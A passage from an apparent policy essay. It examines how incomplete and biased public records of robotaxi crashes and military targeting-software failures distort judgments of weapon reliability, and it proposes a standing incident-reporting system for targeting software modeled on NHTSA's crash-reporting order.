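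The more failures remain hidden, the larger this distortion can be. If half of 100 car failures hurt someone and 80 of the 100 are public, the share of public cases that hurt someone must be between about 38% and 63%. If half of 100 weapon failures are false alarms and only five of the 100 are public, anywhere from none to all of those five could be false alarms.

The real road record is less than 80% complete, since it mostly leaves out near misses. The failures that become public tend to have hurt someone or damaged something. They also come mostly from American cities, where the reporting order applies and robotaxi companies have chosen to operate. The most common failures in Phoenix may not be the most common in a country with snow for half the year.

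The best-documented weapon failures are those that left a recording. The Vincennes returned to port with its tapes, but a drone that crashes into its target usually destroys its own computer, and jamming may have stopped it from sending back any video. Such drones are the weapons for which road crashes are the closest precedent, but they may leave the least evidence of what their classifiers did.

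Whether an error becomes known also depends on who the victims are. An air force investigates when it loses one of its own jets, and commercial satellites and reporters can show that a missile hit a school. If a drone mistakes a farm truck for a military vehicle in a village under enemy control, its operators may record a successful strike. If the drone fails to detect a tank, that error may go unnoticed too, because the operators don't know the tank was there.

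### Good records and relevant records

The road cases are better documented, so there is much better evidence of how the Tempe failure unfolded. People who favor these cases can easily conclude that they are also better evidence about weapons, but even a complete log of a lidar-equipped car does not make the car's errors relevant to a missile battery that classifies radar tracks.

Documentation still matters for judging relevance, because developers have to know what caused a failure before they can check whether their weapon shares the cause. The F/A-18 shootdown may be highly relevant to a modern Patriot, but Hawley and Central Command describe different causes. Since a developer can't be sure which account is right, it makes sense to test for both causes. Ignoring the case because its record is poor would bias the evidence toward machines whose failures are investigated most openly.

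The small number of documented failures doesn't show that weapons with learned perception are safer. The documented ones include Maven's poor early accuracy and the Ukrainian drones that miss camouflaged targets, but even a complete lack of public failures would prove little. If each failure had a 5% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that *n* failures would all stay secret would be 0.95ⁿ. For 59 failures that is about 5%, so a weapon could have dozens of failures without any becoming public.

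If each failure independently had a 5% chance of becoming public, silence would be some evidence against a very large number of failures. The chance of hearing nothing would be 60% after 10 failures but only 0.6% after 100. In practice, though, an army may classify everything about a weapon. If there is a 95% chance that it keeps all of a weapon's failures secret and a 5% chance that it publishes them all, the chance of hearing nothing is 95% whether the weapon has failed 10 times or 100. An outsider then can't use the silence to tell a reliable weapon from an unreliable one.

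An army has military reasons to hide the performance of a weapon that works well, including its detection range and which targets it recognizes, so secrecy is not evidence that a weapon is unusually bad either.

### Companies also withhold evidence

The public record of road failures is also incomplete, though less so than that of military accidents. It still lacks the classifier scores from Uber's crash in Tempe. Cruise misled its regulator, NHTSA, about its 2023 crash in San Francisco by omitting from its first written report that the car had dragged a woman. In November 2024 the company admitted to filing a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

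The Cruise case shows why it matters that people outside the company can check. California regulators soon had Cruise's video too, and federal officials could demand an explanation. In the Minab case, journalists found the school's walls in commercial satellite images without the Pentagon's help, but they could not learn from such images which warnings appeared on a planner's screen.

Militaries have sometimes published more than a company would have volunteered. Fogarty's report contradicted his own side's account, and the British board criticized an ally's weapon and its crew's training. These inquiries are better evidence than a robotaxi company's press release, and it would be a mistake to discount them only because officers conducted them.

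### Proposals for reporting military incidents

The proposals on Minab would force the release of the findings on that one strike, and the Senate proposal would also cover three strikes in Yemen. None would set up a permanent system for reporting errors by targeting software. The Pentagon already has to send Congress an annual report on civilian casualties, but a casualty count does not show whether a classifier, an old database entry or a hurried reviewer was at fault.

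A standing rule modeled on NHTSA's order would work better in one respect, because NHTSA's deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the company cannot postpone it by leaving an investigation open. Congress could likewise require a first report within days whenever a strike kills civilians or friendly troops while targeting software is in use. The report could go to an office outside the chain of command whose staff are cleared to read secret material, and a public summary could follow.

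To be useful to developers, such reports would have to include details that the crash-reporting order and casualty counts leave out: the software version, the label and its score, the decision threshold, and what the operator could see. The office would also need to know how many times forces had used the software, so that it could calculate a failure rate. Near misses would be useful to report too, because when someone stops a strike at the last moment, as happened with the farmer whom Maven detected, the error can still be corrected and the people who made it are available to explain it.

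Reporting of this kind could help even if most of it stayed secret, as long as it reached the developers and crews with clearance to read it. Before the 2003 shootdowns, the Army's own tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover the problem.
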